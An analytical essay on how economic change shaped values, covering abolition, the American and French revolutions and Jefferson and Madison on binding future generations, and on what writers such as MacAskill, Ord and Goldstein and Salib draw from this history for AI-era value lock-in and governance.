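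| Political hierarchy | Strongly opposed | Accepted as natural | Opposed |
| Inequality of wealth | Strongly opposed | Accepted | Partly accepted |
| Male dominance | Moderate | Extreme | Opposed |
| Chance of a violent death | About 10% | About 5% | 1–2% over the twentieth century, 0.7% today |

These are rough estimates, particularly for prehistoric people, who left only bones and tools. The large rise in energy use is more certain. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, Morris (2022) finds his figures similar to those of the geoscientist Earl Cook, who put North American consumption in the 1970s at 230,000 kilocalories a day.

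Morris attributes the change in values to competition between societies. Farming societies needed irrigation, roads and armies, and those that accepted rulers organised these better than those that did not. Families with enough land preferred to work it themselves, so a king who wanted a pyramid could not hire enough labourers and forced people to build it. Ploughing favoured upper-body strength, and farming women had more children than foraging women, so men increasingly worked in the fields and women at home. Over thousands of years, societies organised in this way conquered their rivals or persuaded them to do the same.

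Fossil fuels changed which social arrangements were beneficial. Factories offered wages that attracted free workers, and their owners needed customers with money to spend. Office work didn't require physical strength, and a country that kept women and the poor uneducated wasted talent that its competitors were using. In the interview *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Morris stresses that energy does not dictate what people believe, but that "energy flows set up the costs and benefits of any decision you make". British politicians widened the franchise without knowing that this would suit an industrial economy, but on Morris's account the country prospered because they did.

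The declarations of 1776 and 1789 seem to count against this theory because they came before the factories. Morris replies that energy use around the North Atlantic had been rising since about 1600, as Britain, France and their neighbours drew on the resources of the Americas. That fits the timing but weakens the link between modern values and fossil fuels. The LessWrong reviewer suspects that energy use is a proxy for the institutions and organisation a society needs before it can use so much energy.

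The evidence is strongest for farming. People on different continents took up agriculture independently, and most of their societies became steeply hierarchical, which is hard to explain by the spread of one set of ideas. Industry began only once, in north-western Europe, and spread from there. Every later industrial country had contact with European ideas, often through conquest, so we can't observe which values an industrial society would have developed without that contact. The philosopher John Danaher, in a generally admiring review for IEET, an American institute for the ethics of technology, thinks the book's data may make it the "flakiest" of Morris's popular books.

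Two of the scholars who replied to Morris in the same book attacked his assumptions rather than his figures. According to Pitetti's 2017 review, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the classicist Richard Seaford accused Morris of treating competition and efficiency as laws of history when they are the ideals of modern capitalism. Morris dismissed the accusation.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2015), in *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, asks how believing Morris's theory would affect a person's values. She separates "positive values", which people happen to hold, from real moral values, which they ought to hold. A woman who opposes slavery thinks it is wrong, not merely unsuited to an economy that runs on coal. If she became convinced that she held her view only because it suited her society's energy supply, she would lose her reason for holding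 it. Korsgaard suggests that people can recognise real moral values but that power and ideology often distort their judgement. On this view, the Greek villager's values would be a mistake that farming society encouraged.

Morris answers that evolution has given nearly everyone some concern for fairness and loyalty, but that people can interpret these only from within a particular society. He thinks no one can step outside foraging, farming and industrial societies to identify the real values. Historical evidence cannot settle this part of the dispute, because Morris could be right about why most farmers accepted kings even if Korsgaard is right that they should not have. But his theory does not show that farmers' values were right for farmers, and he needs a further argument for his claim that moral philosophers are wasting their time looking for a single best set of values.

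### Does development make countries democratic?

Social scientists have tested a related idea, modernisation theory, on recent data. It holds that economic development changes people's values and eventually makes democracy more likely. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew on surveys from 81 societies for *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005). They found that answers to a long list of questions vary along two main lines:

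- Traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, contrast with secular and rational ones.
- Survival values, which put economic and physical security first, contrast with self-expression values, such as tolerance, trust and a wish to take part in decisions.

Richer countries score higher on both secular and self-expression values, but a country's history also affects its values. The United States is more religious than its income would suggest, and many formerly communist countries are secular but put survival ahead of self-expression.

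Inglehart and Welzel argue that secular values and attachment to individual freedom spread at different stages of development. Industrialisation makes people more secular, as they come to trust engineers and officials more than priests. It doesn't make them more attached to individual freedom, because factory work is as regimented as life under a landlord. Industrial countries have been fascist and communist as well as democratic. Self-expression values, which emphasise individual freedom, spread later, when most people feel secure and many work with information. If Inglehart and Welzel are right, the Industrial Revolution on its own explains the decline of inherited religious authority much better than it explains liberal democracy.

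Boix also argues that early factories, which relied on unskilled and badly paid workers, made democracy harder to achieve because property owners feared what poor voters would do. Later, he argues, electricity and the assembly line raised the demand for skilled workers, whose growing prosperity made universal suffrage less threatening to the rich. Nicholas Crafts disputes the figures Boix relies on for early Britain, in which labour's share of income falls sharply. The timing still supports Boix, since most countries adopted universal male suffrage long after their first factories opened.

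The link between wealth and democracy may not be causal. In "Income and Democracy" (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared confirmed that richer countries are more democratic on average. They then compared each country with itself at different dates. If income causes democracy, a country should become more democratic after periods when it grows faster than others. They found no such pattern between 1960 and 2000, or in a smaller sample covering the whole twentieth century.

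"Income and Democracy" concluded that earlier history had made some countries both rich and democratic. European settlers, for example, brought representative assemblies to some colonies and set up plantations or mines with forced labour in others, and those differences lasted for centuries.

Their method could miss a real effect, because a country that already scores at the top for democracy cannot score higher however fast it grows, and an effect that takes several generations might not appear in forty years of data. In a 2011 article, Boix used records going back to the nineteenth century and found that income promoted democracy, though the effect depended on which great powers dominated the world at the time. Modernisation theory may therefore describe a weak, slow tendency, but a government could not rely on it to bring freedom within a decade or two of an economic boom.

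Inglehart and Welzel measured values directly and argued that self-expression values lead to democracy. Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen tested this claim in 2017, accounting for lasting differences between countries and for democracy's influence on values. They found no robust evidence for the claim.

### Was the abolition of slavery inevitable?

Abolition is a good test of whether economic change made modern values inevitable. Most farming societies had some form of forced labour, and almost nobody defends slavery today. Morris attributes the change to industry, which made free workers easier to hire and needed customers who, unlike enslaved people, could buy its goods.

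The historian Christopher Leslie Brown gives a more political explanation in *Moral Capital* (2006). Some Britons had disliked slavery for generations without trying to end it, and Brown thinks the American Revolution turned this dislike into a campaign. During the quarrel over taxes, each side used slavery to embarrass the other. Samuel Johnson asked why "the loudest yelps for liberty" came from slave drivers, and colonists blamed British merchants for the slave trade. After losing the war, Britons worried about their country's moral character, and opposing the slave trade offered a way to restore it, which is what Brown means by "moral capital".

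American independence also divided the slaveholders. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, planters in Virginia and South Carolina could have joined those in Jamaica and Barbados to resist reform. Instead, the committee founded in London in 1787 to abolish the slave trade faced only the Caribbean planters and their allies. More than 10,000 people in Manchester signed a petition against the trade that winter, although the town's mills depended on cotton grown by enslaved people. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire.

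In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill uses Brown's work to argue that moral progress can depend on chance. He thinks slavery might still be legal and widespread if the abolitionist movement had not succeeded when it did. Slavery was still profitable when Britain gave it up. Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and paid the enslaved people nothing. The Royal Navy also spent decades hunting slave ships.

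Some historians find the economic explanation more convincing. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abandoned slavery after the sugar colonies had declined and industrialists no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies had been thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade, and most historians now accept much of his evidence. In 1985 Thomas Haskell proposed a subtler connection that doesn't require slavery to have become unprofitable. He thought long-distance trade taught people to consider the distant effects of their actions, and so to feel responsible for strangers' suffering that their ancestors had seen as nobody's fault.

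Brown's evidence explains why a movement arose in Britain in the 1780s. To support his larger claim, MacAskill needs to show that without this movement no other would have succeeded for a very long time. Vermont banned adult slavery in its constitution of 1777, and enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, won their freedom by revolt in the 1790s. Russia freed its serfs in 1861 with no mass campaign like Britain's, partly because defeat in the Crimean War had shown how backward the country was. These cases suggest several routes to abolition, which makes it less likely that abolition would have failed completely without the British movement.

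These cases aren't fully independent, however. The same revolutionary ideas influenced Vermont, France and Haiti, and Britain pressured Brazil and other countries to stop trading slaves. The reviewer proposes, in the comments under the LessWrong review, comparing places that had similar economies but no cultural contact. Hardly any such places were left by the nineteenth century.

The return of forced labour in industrial countries is better evidence for MacAskill. Nazi Germany forced more than 12 million people to work for it, and the Soviet Union ran a vast system of labour camps while building modern steelworks and power stations. Neither regime lasted, but Germany fell because foreign armies defeated it, not because forced labour had economic drawbacks. Factories evidently work well with free labour, but an industrial state can use forced labour for decades if nobody can stop it.

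The survival of democracy may also have depended on chance. On Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson quotes the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who points out that the United States was founded just before industrialisation and became large enough to survive the world wars that followed. Deudney thinks that without American power, there would probably have been no democracies left by the end of the twentieth century. Hanson argues that if the American continents had never existed, older kinds of empire would probably have won the great wars and might well still govern most of the world.

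### Cotton and the growth of American slavery

In the United States, the Industrial Revolution at first greatly expanded slavery. British mills needed raw cotton, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which separated the fibre from the seeds, made short-fibred cotton profitable to grow across the South. American cotton output rose from about 1.5 million pounds in 1790 to around 2 billion in 1860. Over the same period, the number of enslaved people grew from about 700,000 to almost 4 million. Several clauses of the Constitution protected slavery throughout these years. Slaveholders and traders moved about a million enslaved people from older states such as Virginia to the new cotton lands, often separating families permanently.

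By the late 1850s, the South supplied roughly three-quarters of Britain's raw cotton. Factory workers in Manchester and enslaved people in Mississippi were part of one system of production, although steam powered only the British half. Slaveholders had no economic reason to give up slavery. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman showed in the 1970s that it was still profitable on the eve of the Civil War, and most economic historians accept this finding even if they reject the rest of Fogel and Engerman's work.

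The average amount of cotton that an enslaved person picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1800 and 1860, and historians disagree about why. Edward Baptist attributes the rise to torture by overseers, who set daily quotas and whipped people who missed them. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute most of it to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. They acknowledge the violence but doubt that it increased enough to explain the trend.

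Scholars have also long disputed how much slavery contributed to British industry. Williams thought its profits had helped to pay for factories, while later economists calculated that they were too small to matter greatly. In 2022, Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth found that areas of Britain whose residents had owned more enslaved people overseas industrialised more, and they concluded that wealth from slavery had sped up the Industrial Revolution.

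Morris can fit the American case into his theory, since the industrial North defeated the South in 1865. But slaveholders had profited from the most advanced industry in the world for seventy years, and the war that ended slavery killed more than 600,000 soldiers. A new technology can strengthen an old form of oppression for several generations, even if it later helps to end that oppression.

### The other values of the period

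Liberal democracy was only one of the ideals that people developed during the two revolutions. Some of these ideals had little to do with factories, while others were a direct response to them.

| Value or doctrine | Early landmark | Relation to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rights and government by consent | Declarations of 1776 and 1789 | Earlier than large-scale industry in both countries |
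| Nationalism | 1789: the French declaration places sovereignty in the nation | Began in politics; railways, newspapers and schools later spread it |
| Conservatism | 1790: Edmund Burke attacks the French Revolution | A reply to political change |
| Women's rights | 1791–92: Olympe de Gouges and Mary Wollstonecraft publish their demands | An extension of revolutionary principles to women |
| Socialism | 1820s: followers of Robert Owen adopt the word. 1848: *The Communist Manifesto* | A response to factories and poverty |
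| The imperial "civilising mission" | 1835: Thomas Macaulay calls for English education in India | Industrial power made European rule look like proof of superiority |

Socialism has the clearest connection with industry. Owen managed a cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland, where he shortened working hours and opened a school. He later proposed communities that would own property together. Marx and Engels expected factory workers to become the majority and take control of the machines. Industry also provoked a religious response, including the papal letter *Rerum Novarum* in 1891.

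Imperial ideology contradicts the idea that industry simply led people towards equality. John Stuart Mill, a leading defender of individual liberty, worked for the East India Company and thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern peoples he called barbarians. Steamships, railways and modern rifles made it cheaper to conquer and govern distant countries, and by 1914 European states and their settlers ruled most of Africa and much of Asia. Morris invites critics to test his theory on values he did not examine. Attitudes to empire would be a good test, because the first people to use fossil fuels on a large scale became more accepting of hierarchy abroad while rejecting it at home. He could reply that the colonial empires collapsed within about two centuries of Watt's patent, a short time by his theory's standards.

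### What might happen to values after AI

Mokyr explains how beliefs affect technology, so his theory offers no forecast of this kind. A new technology could change people's political values or leave them unchanged without contradicting anything he claims.

Morris expects people to abandon many of today's values fairly soon and adopt others that suit a new source of wealth and power. In the 2022 interview he calculated that if development continued to accelerate as it did in the twentieth century, the next hundred years would change human life more than the previous 100,000 had. He pointed to the combination of computing, genetics and nanotechnology, which could alter human beings themselves. His explanation of why equality spread also gives a reason to worry about AI. On his account, industrial countries gained by educating everyone because they needed everyone's talents, and machines that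 supply those talents would remove that advantage.

Inglehart had a similar worry for different reasons. In *Cultural Evolution* (2018), he described an "artificial intelligence society" in which a small group takes most of the gains and even educated workers lose their bargaining power. He thought people who feel insecure become more hostile to outsiders and more willing to accept an authoritarian leader, so the spread of self-expression values could reverse. On his theory, AI would instead help those values spread if governments shared its benefits widely enough to make people feel safe. A rise in average income would not be enough if people still felt insecure.

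In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagined an economy where computer copies of human minds do most of the work. Because owners could copy workers cheaply, competition would push wages down to the cost of running each copy. He expected these minds to return to something like farmers' values, with more emphasis on hard work and self-control than on leisure and personal freedom. His forecast depends on a technology that does not exist, but it follows the same logic as Morris's book, that economic conditions shape values.

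*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes liberal institutions as a balance that depended on both past events and the available technology, and that is not guaranteed to last. More capable AI could give governments overwhelming power to watch and control people. It could also give private groups so much power that governments can no longer keep order.

MacAskill draws a different conclusion from the contingency of abolition. If it depended partly on a few campaigners and a lost war, then the values that prevail when advanced AI arrives may also owe a great deal to chance. British slaveholders in 1780 had wealth, seats in Parliament and the law on their side, but they could not stop the next generation from changing its mind. MacAskill fears that a government or company could build AI systems that pursue the prevailing values indefinitely, since software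 does not age and can copy itself exactly. Morris expects useless values to lose out in competition, but MacAskill thinks whoever controls such systems might be able to end the competition. He therefore wants people to keep many moral views open to debate before anyone gains that control.

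## What lessons do the American and French revolutions offer for managing a transition?

The American and French revolutionaries began with similar declarations of rights. The Americans then wrote a federal constitution in 1787 that is still in force. The French adopted four constitutions between 1791 and 1799, one of which never took effect, and later came under the rule of an emperor. This contrast is relevant if AI forces societies to rewrite their institutions quickly.

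### How the Americans replaced a failing constitution

The first national constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, did not work. Under the Articles, in force from 1781, each state had one vote in Congress, and there was no president or system of national courts. Congress could not tax. The Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* explains that Congress asked the states for fixed sums and let them decide how to raise the money. Many states paid late or not at all. Amending the Articles required every state to agree, so Rhode Island alone defeated a proposed 5% import duty in 1782.

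In 1786 indebted farmers in Massachusetts began closing courts to stop creditors from seizing their land. Congress could not pay for troops, and wealthy Bostonians lent the state money to put down the rebellion. The following May, delegates from twelve states met in Philadelphia. Congress had told them only to revise the Articles of Confederation, but they spent four months writing a replacement in secret, with a president, national courts and a Congress that could tax. They also decided that it would take effect once nine states ratified it, although the Articles required all thirteen to approve any change.

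Each state then elected a convention to accept or reject the plan, and some of the votes were close. Massachusetts approved it by 187 to 168 and New York by 30 to 27. Opponents complained above all that it contained no list of rights. In Massachusetts, supporters won over some doubters by agreeing to recommend amendments, and other states copied the idea. James Madison, who had done much to design the new government, had thought a bill of rights unnecessary, but he steered one through the first Congress. The states ratified ten amendments by the end of 1791. The losing side had gained part of what it wanted and mostly accepted the new government, though women, enslaved people and Native nations had no vote at any stage.

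### How the French lost theirs

The French National Assembly declared the rights of man in August 1789 and took two more years to finish a constitution. Its preamble abolished nobility, hereditary offices and every other institution "injurious to liberty and equality of rights" (HistoryWiz, *French Constitution of 1791*, 2015). The constitution kept the king, but few people trusted Louis XVI to uphold it because he had tried to flee the country in June 1791.

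Richardson relates that in the spring of 1789 Lafayette wanted Louis to issue a charter of rights voluntarily. Jefferson later thought the king had missed this earlier chance, which might have led to a peaceful constitutional monarchy. He may have been right, but a charter would not have paid the crown's debts or lowered the price of bread.

France went to war with Austria in April 1792, and an uprising in Paris overthrew the monarchy in August. By March 1793 the new republic was also fighting Prussia, Spain and Britain. Its assembly, the National Convention, ordered the conscription of 300,000 men, which set off a huge rebellion in the Vendée, in western France. In Paris, armed crowds forced the Convention to expel the leaders of its more moderate faction, the Girondins.

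The remaining deputies wrote a new constitution between 5 and 24 June 1793. According to the Université populaire de Toulouse's *La Constitution de 1793 et ses critiques*, this speed made the constitution harder to criticise. The constitution gave all adult men the vote, promised public assistance and education, and recognised a right of insurrection against a government that violated the people's rights. Voters approved it by about 1.8 million votes to fewer than 13,000. In October the Convention declared that the government would remain "revolutionary until the peace", and it never put the constitution into effect.

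Courts sentenced 16,594 people to death during the Terror. Another 18,000 to 23,000 may have died in prison or without trial, according to figures from the historian Hugh Gough in Live Science's *What was the Reign of Terror?* Neither number includes most of the dead in the Vendée. *A Vicious Civil War in the French Revolution* (2023) puts the deaths there at up to 170,000 rebels and 30,000 republican soldiers.

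The Terror ended after the Convention turned on its most prominent leader, Maximilien Robespierre, and executed him in July 1794. A more conservative constitution in 1795 created a five-man executive called the Directory. When elections went against the directors, they annulled the results, and in 1799 some of them helped Napoleon seize power. He ended effective elections but kept some of the revolution's changes. Walton (2019), in *Reevaluating Terror in the French Revolution*, notes that Napoleon did not restore the nobles' tax privileges or return the Church's land.

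### Explanations for the difference

Edmund Burke, a member of the British Parliament who had sympathised with the American colonists, criticised the French revolutionaries' method. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he argued that reformers should repair old institutions instead of designing new ones from general principles, because old institutions hold practical knowledge that no single generation could work out alone. He predicted that the army would grow mutinous until some popular general won its obedience and became master of the state.

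Burke's forecast was impressive because he made it before the war, the republic or the Terror. His explanation fits America less well. The Americans kept their local assemblies, juries and English common law, but they abolished monarchy and replaced their first national constitution after a few years. *1776 and 1789*, a conservative essay in The American Mind, follows Burke's admirer Russell Kirk in presenting the American Revolution as a defence of inherited liberties. The essay does not mention that the Americans also inherited slavery.

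Thomas Paine, the author of *Common Sense*, replied to Burke in *Rights of Man* (1791–92), arguing that French crowds had learned cruelty from their governments' public executions. He later sat in the Convention, opposed the king's execution and spent ten months in prison. In 1795 he still defended the revolution's principles. He argued that the violence would not have happened if the Convention had put a constitution into effect, because without one, no rules restrain the party in power. But the deputies had suspended the constitution during a civil war, and it is far from clear that an election then would have calmed the country.

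The philosopher Hannah Arendt gave a different answer in *On Revolution* (1963). She argued that the Americans could concentrate on designing a government because most free colonists were not desperately poor. In France, hungry crowds entered politics, and leaders who felt bound to relieve their misery became impatient with legal limits. She also stressed that Americans had long practised self-government in towns and colonial assemblies. Arendt acknowledged that slavery hid the worst American poverty.

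Walton objects that the early French revolutionaries did not set out to solve poverty by political means. They freed the grain trade, refused to cap bread prices and abolished the guilds. These policies caused a great deal of unrest, and he suggests that the revolution turned to social questions because the policies had failed. If he is right, the turn to social questions was an effect of the crisis, not its cause as Arendt thought.

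Many historians now give more weight to war, bankruptcy and the weakness of the state. Gopnik, in *Was the French Reign of Terror Really Terrible?*, contrasts François Furet and Simon Schama, who saw the Terror as implicit in the attempt to start society afresh, with David Andress, who treats it as one episode in a civil war that flared up repeatedly until 1871. The locations of the death sentences support Andress. In a count published in 1935, the historian Donald Greer found that about seven in ten came from the west and south-east, where there had been armed revolts, and only about one in six from Paris.

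Annie Jourdan, whose history of the revolution Walton reviews, goes further and denies that France was exceptionally violent. She estimates that 1.15% to 1.9% of the French population were casualties between 1789 and 1799, against 0.9% to 1.52% of Americans between 1775 and 1783. But a larger share of Americans went into exile, 1% to 2% compared with 0.4% to 0.5% of the French. Walton warns that the figures measure different kinds of violence and support only tentative conclusions. Most American deaths came from a war of independence, so similar casualty rates do not mean that the two governments treated their opponents alike.

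War also doesn't explain the timing of the last executions. Nearly 1,300 people died in six weeks during June and July 1794, when French armies were winning and the main Vendée rebellion had collapsed. Jourdan blames administrative failures. Officials had moved provincial suspects to Paris, the overcrowded prisons raised fears of a plot, and Robespierre's allies bypassed the commissions that were supposed to check cases before trial. Walton thinks ideas mattered as well. Royalists and radicals both believed that sovereignty was undivided, which made it hard to see an opponent as loyal.

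In the most plausible account, war and debt created the emergency, while weak institutions and political beliefs shaped the response. This gives only limited support to Burke's advice, because gradual reform may be wise, but a bankrupt government facing invasion may not be able to choose it. A government that wanted to avoid France's experience during rapid economic change would need sound finances and a safe way for its opponents to lose political disputes, as well as good principles.

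### Rights used against people

Both revolutions produced laws that used the language of self-government or freedom to take freedom away. The American Constitution barred Congress until 1808 from prohibiting the "importation of such Persons" as the existing states "shall think proper to admit". These were mainly enslaved Africans. The clause treated the slave trade as each state's own decision and, like the rest of the original document, did not use the word "slavery".

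The first full draft of the Constitution would have stopped Congress from ever banning the slave trade. A committee then proposed ending this protection in 1800, and Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina persuaded the delegates to extend it to 1808. His colleague John Rutledge worried that three-quarters of the states might amend the clause sooner, and said he could never agree to give states without slaves that power. The delegates therefore also barred amendments to the clause until 1808.

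Congress voted in March 1807 to ban the slave trade from 1 January 1808, the earliest date the Constitution allowed. The deadline had given opponents a fixed date to work toward, but it also encouraged traders to hurry, and South Carolina alone imported about 40,000 people in the final few years. Justia's *Importation of Slaves* records that Chief Justice Roger Taney still cited the constitutional clause in the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, as evidence that Black Americans could not be citizens.

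In 1791 France used the rights of man to justify banning workers' associations. Parisian tradesmen were organising for higher wages, and Isaac Le Chapelier, a deputy, proposed the ban. Historians often describe his law as a product of revolutionary equality, and it did grow out of the abolition of guilds, whose members had enjoyed special privileges. But the text itself appeals to liberty. In the translation in the Center for History and New Media's *Le Chapelier Law*, agreements among workers to set the price of their labour are "contrary to the principles of liberty and the Constitution".

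Le Chapelier explained the reasoning in his speech to the Assembly, printed in the Archives parlementaires' *Adoption du décret sur les assemblées de citoyens du même état*. He said that only the interest of each individual and the general interest remained, and that nobody was allowed to persuade citizens to pursue an interest in between. He said each worker should bargain alone with an employer. He also conceded, to murmurs from the deputies, that wages ought to be somewhat higher, because people who lack necessities live in a dependence close to slavery.

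The workers had said their associations would support sick or unemployed members. Le Chapelier answered that this was the nation's job, though the decree made no provision for it. One deputy asked for a day to consider a measure of such importance, but the Assembly refused. Organisers faced a fine of 500 livres and the loss of their political rights for a year. The law also forbade employers to combine, but an employer with many workers needed an association much less than the workers did. French trade unions remained illegal until 1884.

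The greatest test of the French declaration came in Saint-Domingue, a Caribbean colony where nearly half a million enslaved people grew sugar and coffee. They revolted in August 1791. Two years later, French officials who needed their help against Spain and Britain declared them free, and in February 1794 the Convention abolished slavery throughout the French empire. Jourdan writes that nearly a third of Saint-Domingue's population "disappeared" between 1791 and 1804, but does not separate deaths from emigration.

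The constitution of 1795 made the colonies subject to the same law as France. Napoleon's constitution of 1799 put them under special laws instead, and in May 1802 he authorised slavery in the colonies that Britain was returning to France. His troops forced freed people in Guadeloupe back into slavery, which lasted there until 1848. He had also sent an army to Saint-Domingue, where resistance became a general war when news arrived from Guadeloupe. The resistance won and declared Haiti independent on 1 January 1804.

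The American clause survived because nobody could amend it. France's abolition of slavery failed because a new ruler could replace the constitution. The effect of making a constitution hard to change depends on what it protects and on whether anyone has the strength to enforce it, so these cases don't support a general rule for or against doing so.

### Jefferson and Madison on binding the future

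Jefferson thought no generation had the right to make permanent laws. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter written in Paris on 6 September 1789, he started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a legal right to use property one does not own outright. The principle was common among writers on natural law, as Sloan (1993) shows in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, but Jefferson drew unusually exact consequences from it.

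Jefferson began by imagining a society in which a whole generation comes of age on the same day and dies on the same day. Such a generation could borrow only what it could repay in its lifetime, since otherwise the land would belong to the dead. In a real society people are born and die all the time, so he looked for the date when most of the adults who had agreed to a law would be dead. French mortality tables gave him a population of 617,703, of whom 348,417 were over 21. Half of those adults would die within 18 years and 8 months.

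Jefferson rounded this up to 19 years. After that, he argued, any debt, law or constitution would bind people by force and not by right. He expected the objection that each generation could repeal the laws it disliked. He replied that repeal would be an adequate substitute only if majorities always got their way, and that in practice unequal representation, bribery and factions allow a minority to keep an old law in place. An expiry date puts the burden of acting on those who want to keep the law.

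Madison answered in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* on 4 February 1790. He called the idea a great one and then took it apart:

- A constitution that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age. It would also encourage factions and might leave the country with no government at all between one constitution and the next.
- The dead leave improvements as well as burdens. A generation that borrows to repel an invasion benefits its descendants, so it can fairly ask them to share the cost.
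- If ordinary laws expired, so would most property rights. Values would fall as each deadline approached, and the shrewdest people would profit from the uncertainty.

Madison proposed that people tacitly consent to existing laws when they do not object to them. Without tacit consent, he argued, Jefferson's own theory would fail, because majority rule is also a rule that earlier generations agreed to. Each person who came of age would have to expressly accept majority rule before a majority could bind them.

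This last argument is Madison's best, but it does not fully answer Jefferson. Silence is poor evidence of consent when people have no practical way to object, and enslaved Americans had none. But under Jefferson's proposal, factions that can block a law's repeal could also block its renewal, so good laws could lapse. Madison still liked Jefferson's principle as a restraint on governments that pass unnecessary burdens to their successors.

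French revolutionaries wrote a similar idea into the 1793 constitution, which was never put into effect. Under Article 28 of the attached declaration, a people had the right to revise, reform and change its constitution at any time, and one generation could not subject future ones to its laws. An earlier draft had added that hereditary office was absurd and tyrannical. The article was milder than Jefferson's plan because it set no expiry date.

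### What writers on AI take from 1776 and 1789

Writers on AI mention the political revolutions far less often than the Industrial Revolution, and many who do mention them borrow little more than a name. In 2022 the Biden White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which had no legal force. Two White House officials had introduced the idea by recalling that Americans adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created. Anthropic uses the word "constitution" for the document that describes how its model Claude should behave, but the company wrote it and no public convention ratified it. Richardson and the American Mind essay compare the two revolutions at length without mentioning AI.

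The question of how far one generation may bind another has influenced the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who both worry about lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses the American Constitution to show that institutions are easiest to change when they are new. Eleven amendments took effect by 1795, and only sixteen have since.

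In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, and then enter a "long reflection". During this period, people would debate what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems under a fixed set of values. He compared the two steps to designing a constitution for humanity. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on the reflection.

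MacAskill's 2026 essay "Viatopia" proposes, as an intermediate goal, a society that is in a good position to find its way to an excellent future, with material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe, good collective decision-making and many options still open. He does not think anyone knows enough to design a utopia. Under his more exact definition, a viatopia must be worth, in expectation, at least half as much as certainty of the best feasible future. If that future scores 100, the futures open to a viatopia, weighted by their probabilities, must average at least 50.

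### The objection that these plans are illiberal

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib called both proposals "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that they sound liberal but could become illiberal in practice. Goldstein and Salib would rather adapt markets and democratic government, which they expect to cope well even with transformative AI.

Goldstein and Salib test viatopia with an imaginary choice. A small group with good morals could seize power and end democracy, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum. Or the country could stay democratic and be certain of a society worth 45%. If failure counts as zero, the expected value is 10% of the maximum for the coup (20% × 50%) and 45% for democracy. But only the coup could reach the threshold for viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are not sure which option MacAskill's theory recommends.

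They object to the long reflection because of economic growth. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. A society that wanted to finish reflecting first would have to prevent that growth, perhaps by banning advanced AI and space settlement. If the long reflection only means continuing to debate values while the economy grows, liberal societies already do that, and it is unclear what the proposal adds.

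Goldstein and Salib argue that even if a superintelligent AI could complete the reflection in an hour, as some people imagine, a government would then have to either impose conclusions people reject or let the AI argue its case like anyone else. If the AI had to argue its case, it might persuade few people.

MacAskill and Ord have a good answer on viatopia. The 50% threshold describes a destination and does not require anyone to maximise the chance of reaching it at any cost. Someone who cares about expected value would choose democracy in the example, and MacAskill could add that people who seize power rarely have good morals. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that MacAskill's concrete proposals are liberal. He wants safeguards against coups that use AI, AI advisers for ordinary citizens and the rule of law in space.

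The best defence of the long reflection is that it need not stop growth. Ord expected other worthwhile projects to continue alongside it, and only irreversible steps would have to wait. People can correct many mistakes in a growing economy, but they may be unable to reverse a decision to give whoever arrives first permanent control of distant resources. Goldstein and Salib reply that trade and regulation would redistribute those resources later, as they did after Standard Oil's early dominance. Their reply holds only if a government is still strong enough to regulate the owners.

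The harder problem for the long reflection is enforcement. Somebody would have to decide which steps are irreversible and stop every country from taking them, possibly for centuries. MacAskill describes a version of this difficulty as the "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in the institutions that protect debate to keep values open to change. Madison accepted a similar trade-off when he preferred a durable constitution to one that expired. Neither MacAskill nor Ord has shown how to create an authority that could enforce the reflection without risking that it becomes the permanent ruler they fear.

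Goldstein and Salib face a related difficulty because they also want to bind future majorities. If AI systems could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could produce the most voters. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that only carry out a particular person's wishes, capping the share of votes that AIs can hold, or limiting how fast AIs may reproduce. Many of these rules would need constitutional protection, modeled on the American Senate and the Bill of Rights, because ordinary legislation would be too easy to reverse.

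The US Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when it allotted House seats to the states, so slave states gained power in Congress from people whom the law treated as property and who could not vote. Constitutional protection helped those states keep this advantage until the Civil War. If the owners of AI systems write the rules about AI voters, those rules could likewise entrench an injustice.

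The convention of 1787 also complicates Goldstein and Salib's advice to adapt existing institutions. The delegates kept state governments, elections and courts, which supports the advice, but they had to ignore the amendment rule in the Articles of Confederation, which let a single state block any change. Adaptation works only when the rules allow it in time, and transformative AI might leave much less time than the Americans had between 1781 and 1787.

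### Turchin on surplus elites

Peter Turchin, a scientist who builds mathematical models of history, asks why countries fall into revolution in the first place. In *End Times* (2023) he develops a theory that the sociologist Jack Goldstone had applied to early modern states. It multiplies three pressures:

*political stress = hardship among ordinary people × competition among elites × weakness of the state*

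Because the terms are multiplied together, stress stays low if any one of them is close to zero. Turchin emphasises "elite overproduction", when a society has many more ambitious, educated people than powerful positions for them. Those who miss out may turn against the system and organise popular anger. Robespierre was a provincial lawyer, and Lenin and Fidel Castro also trained in law.

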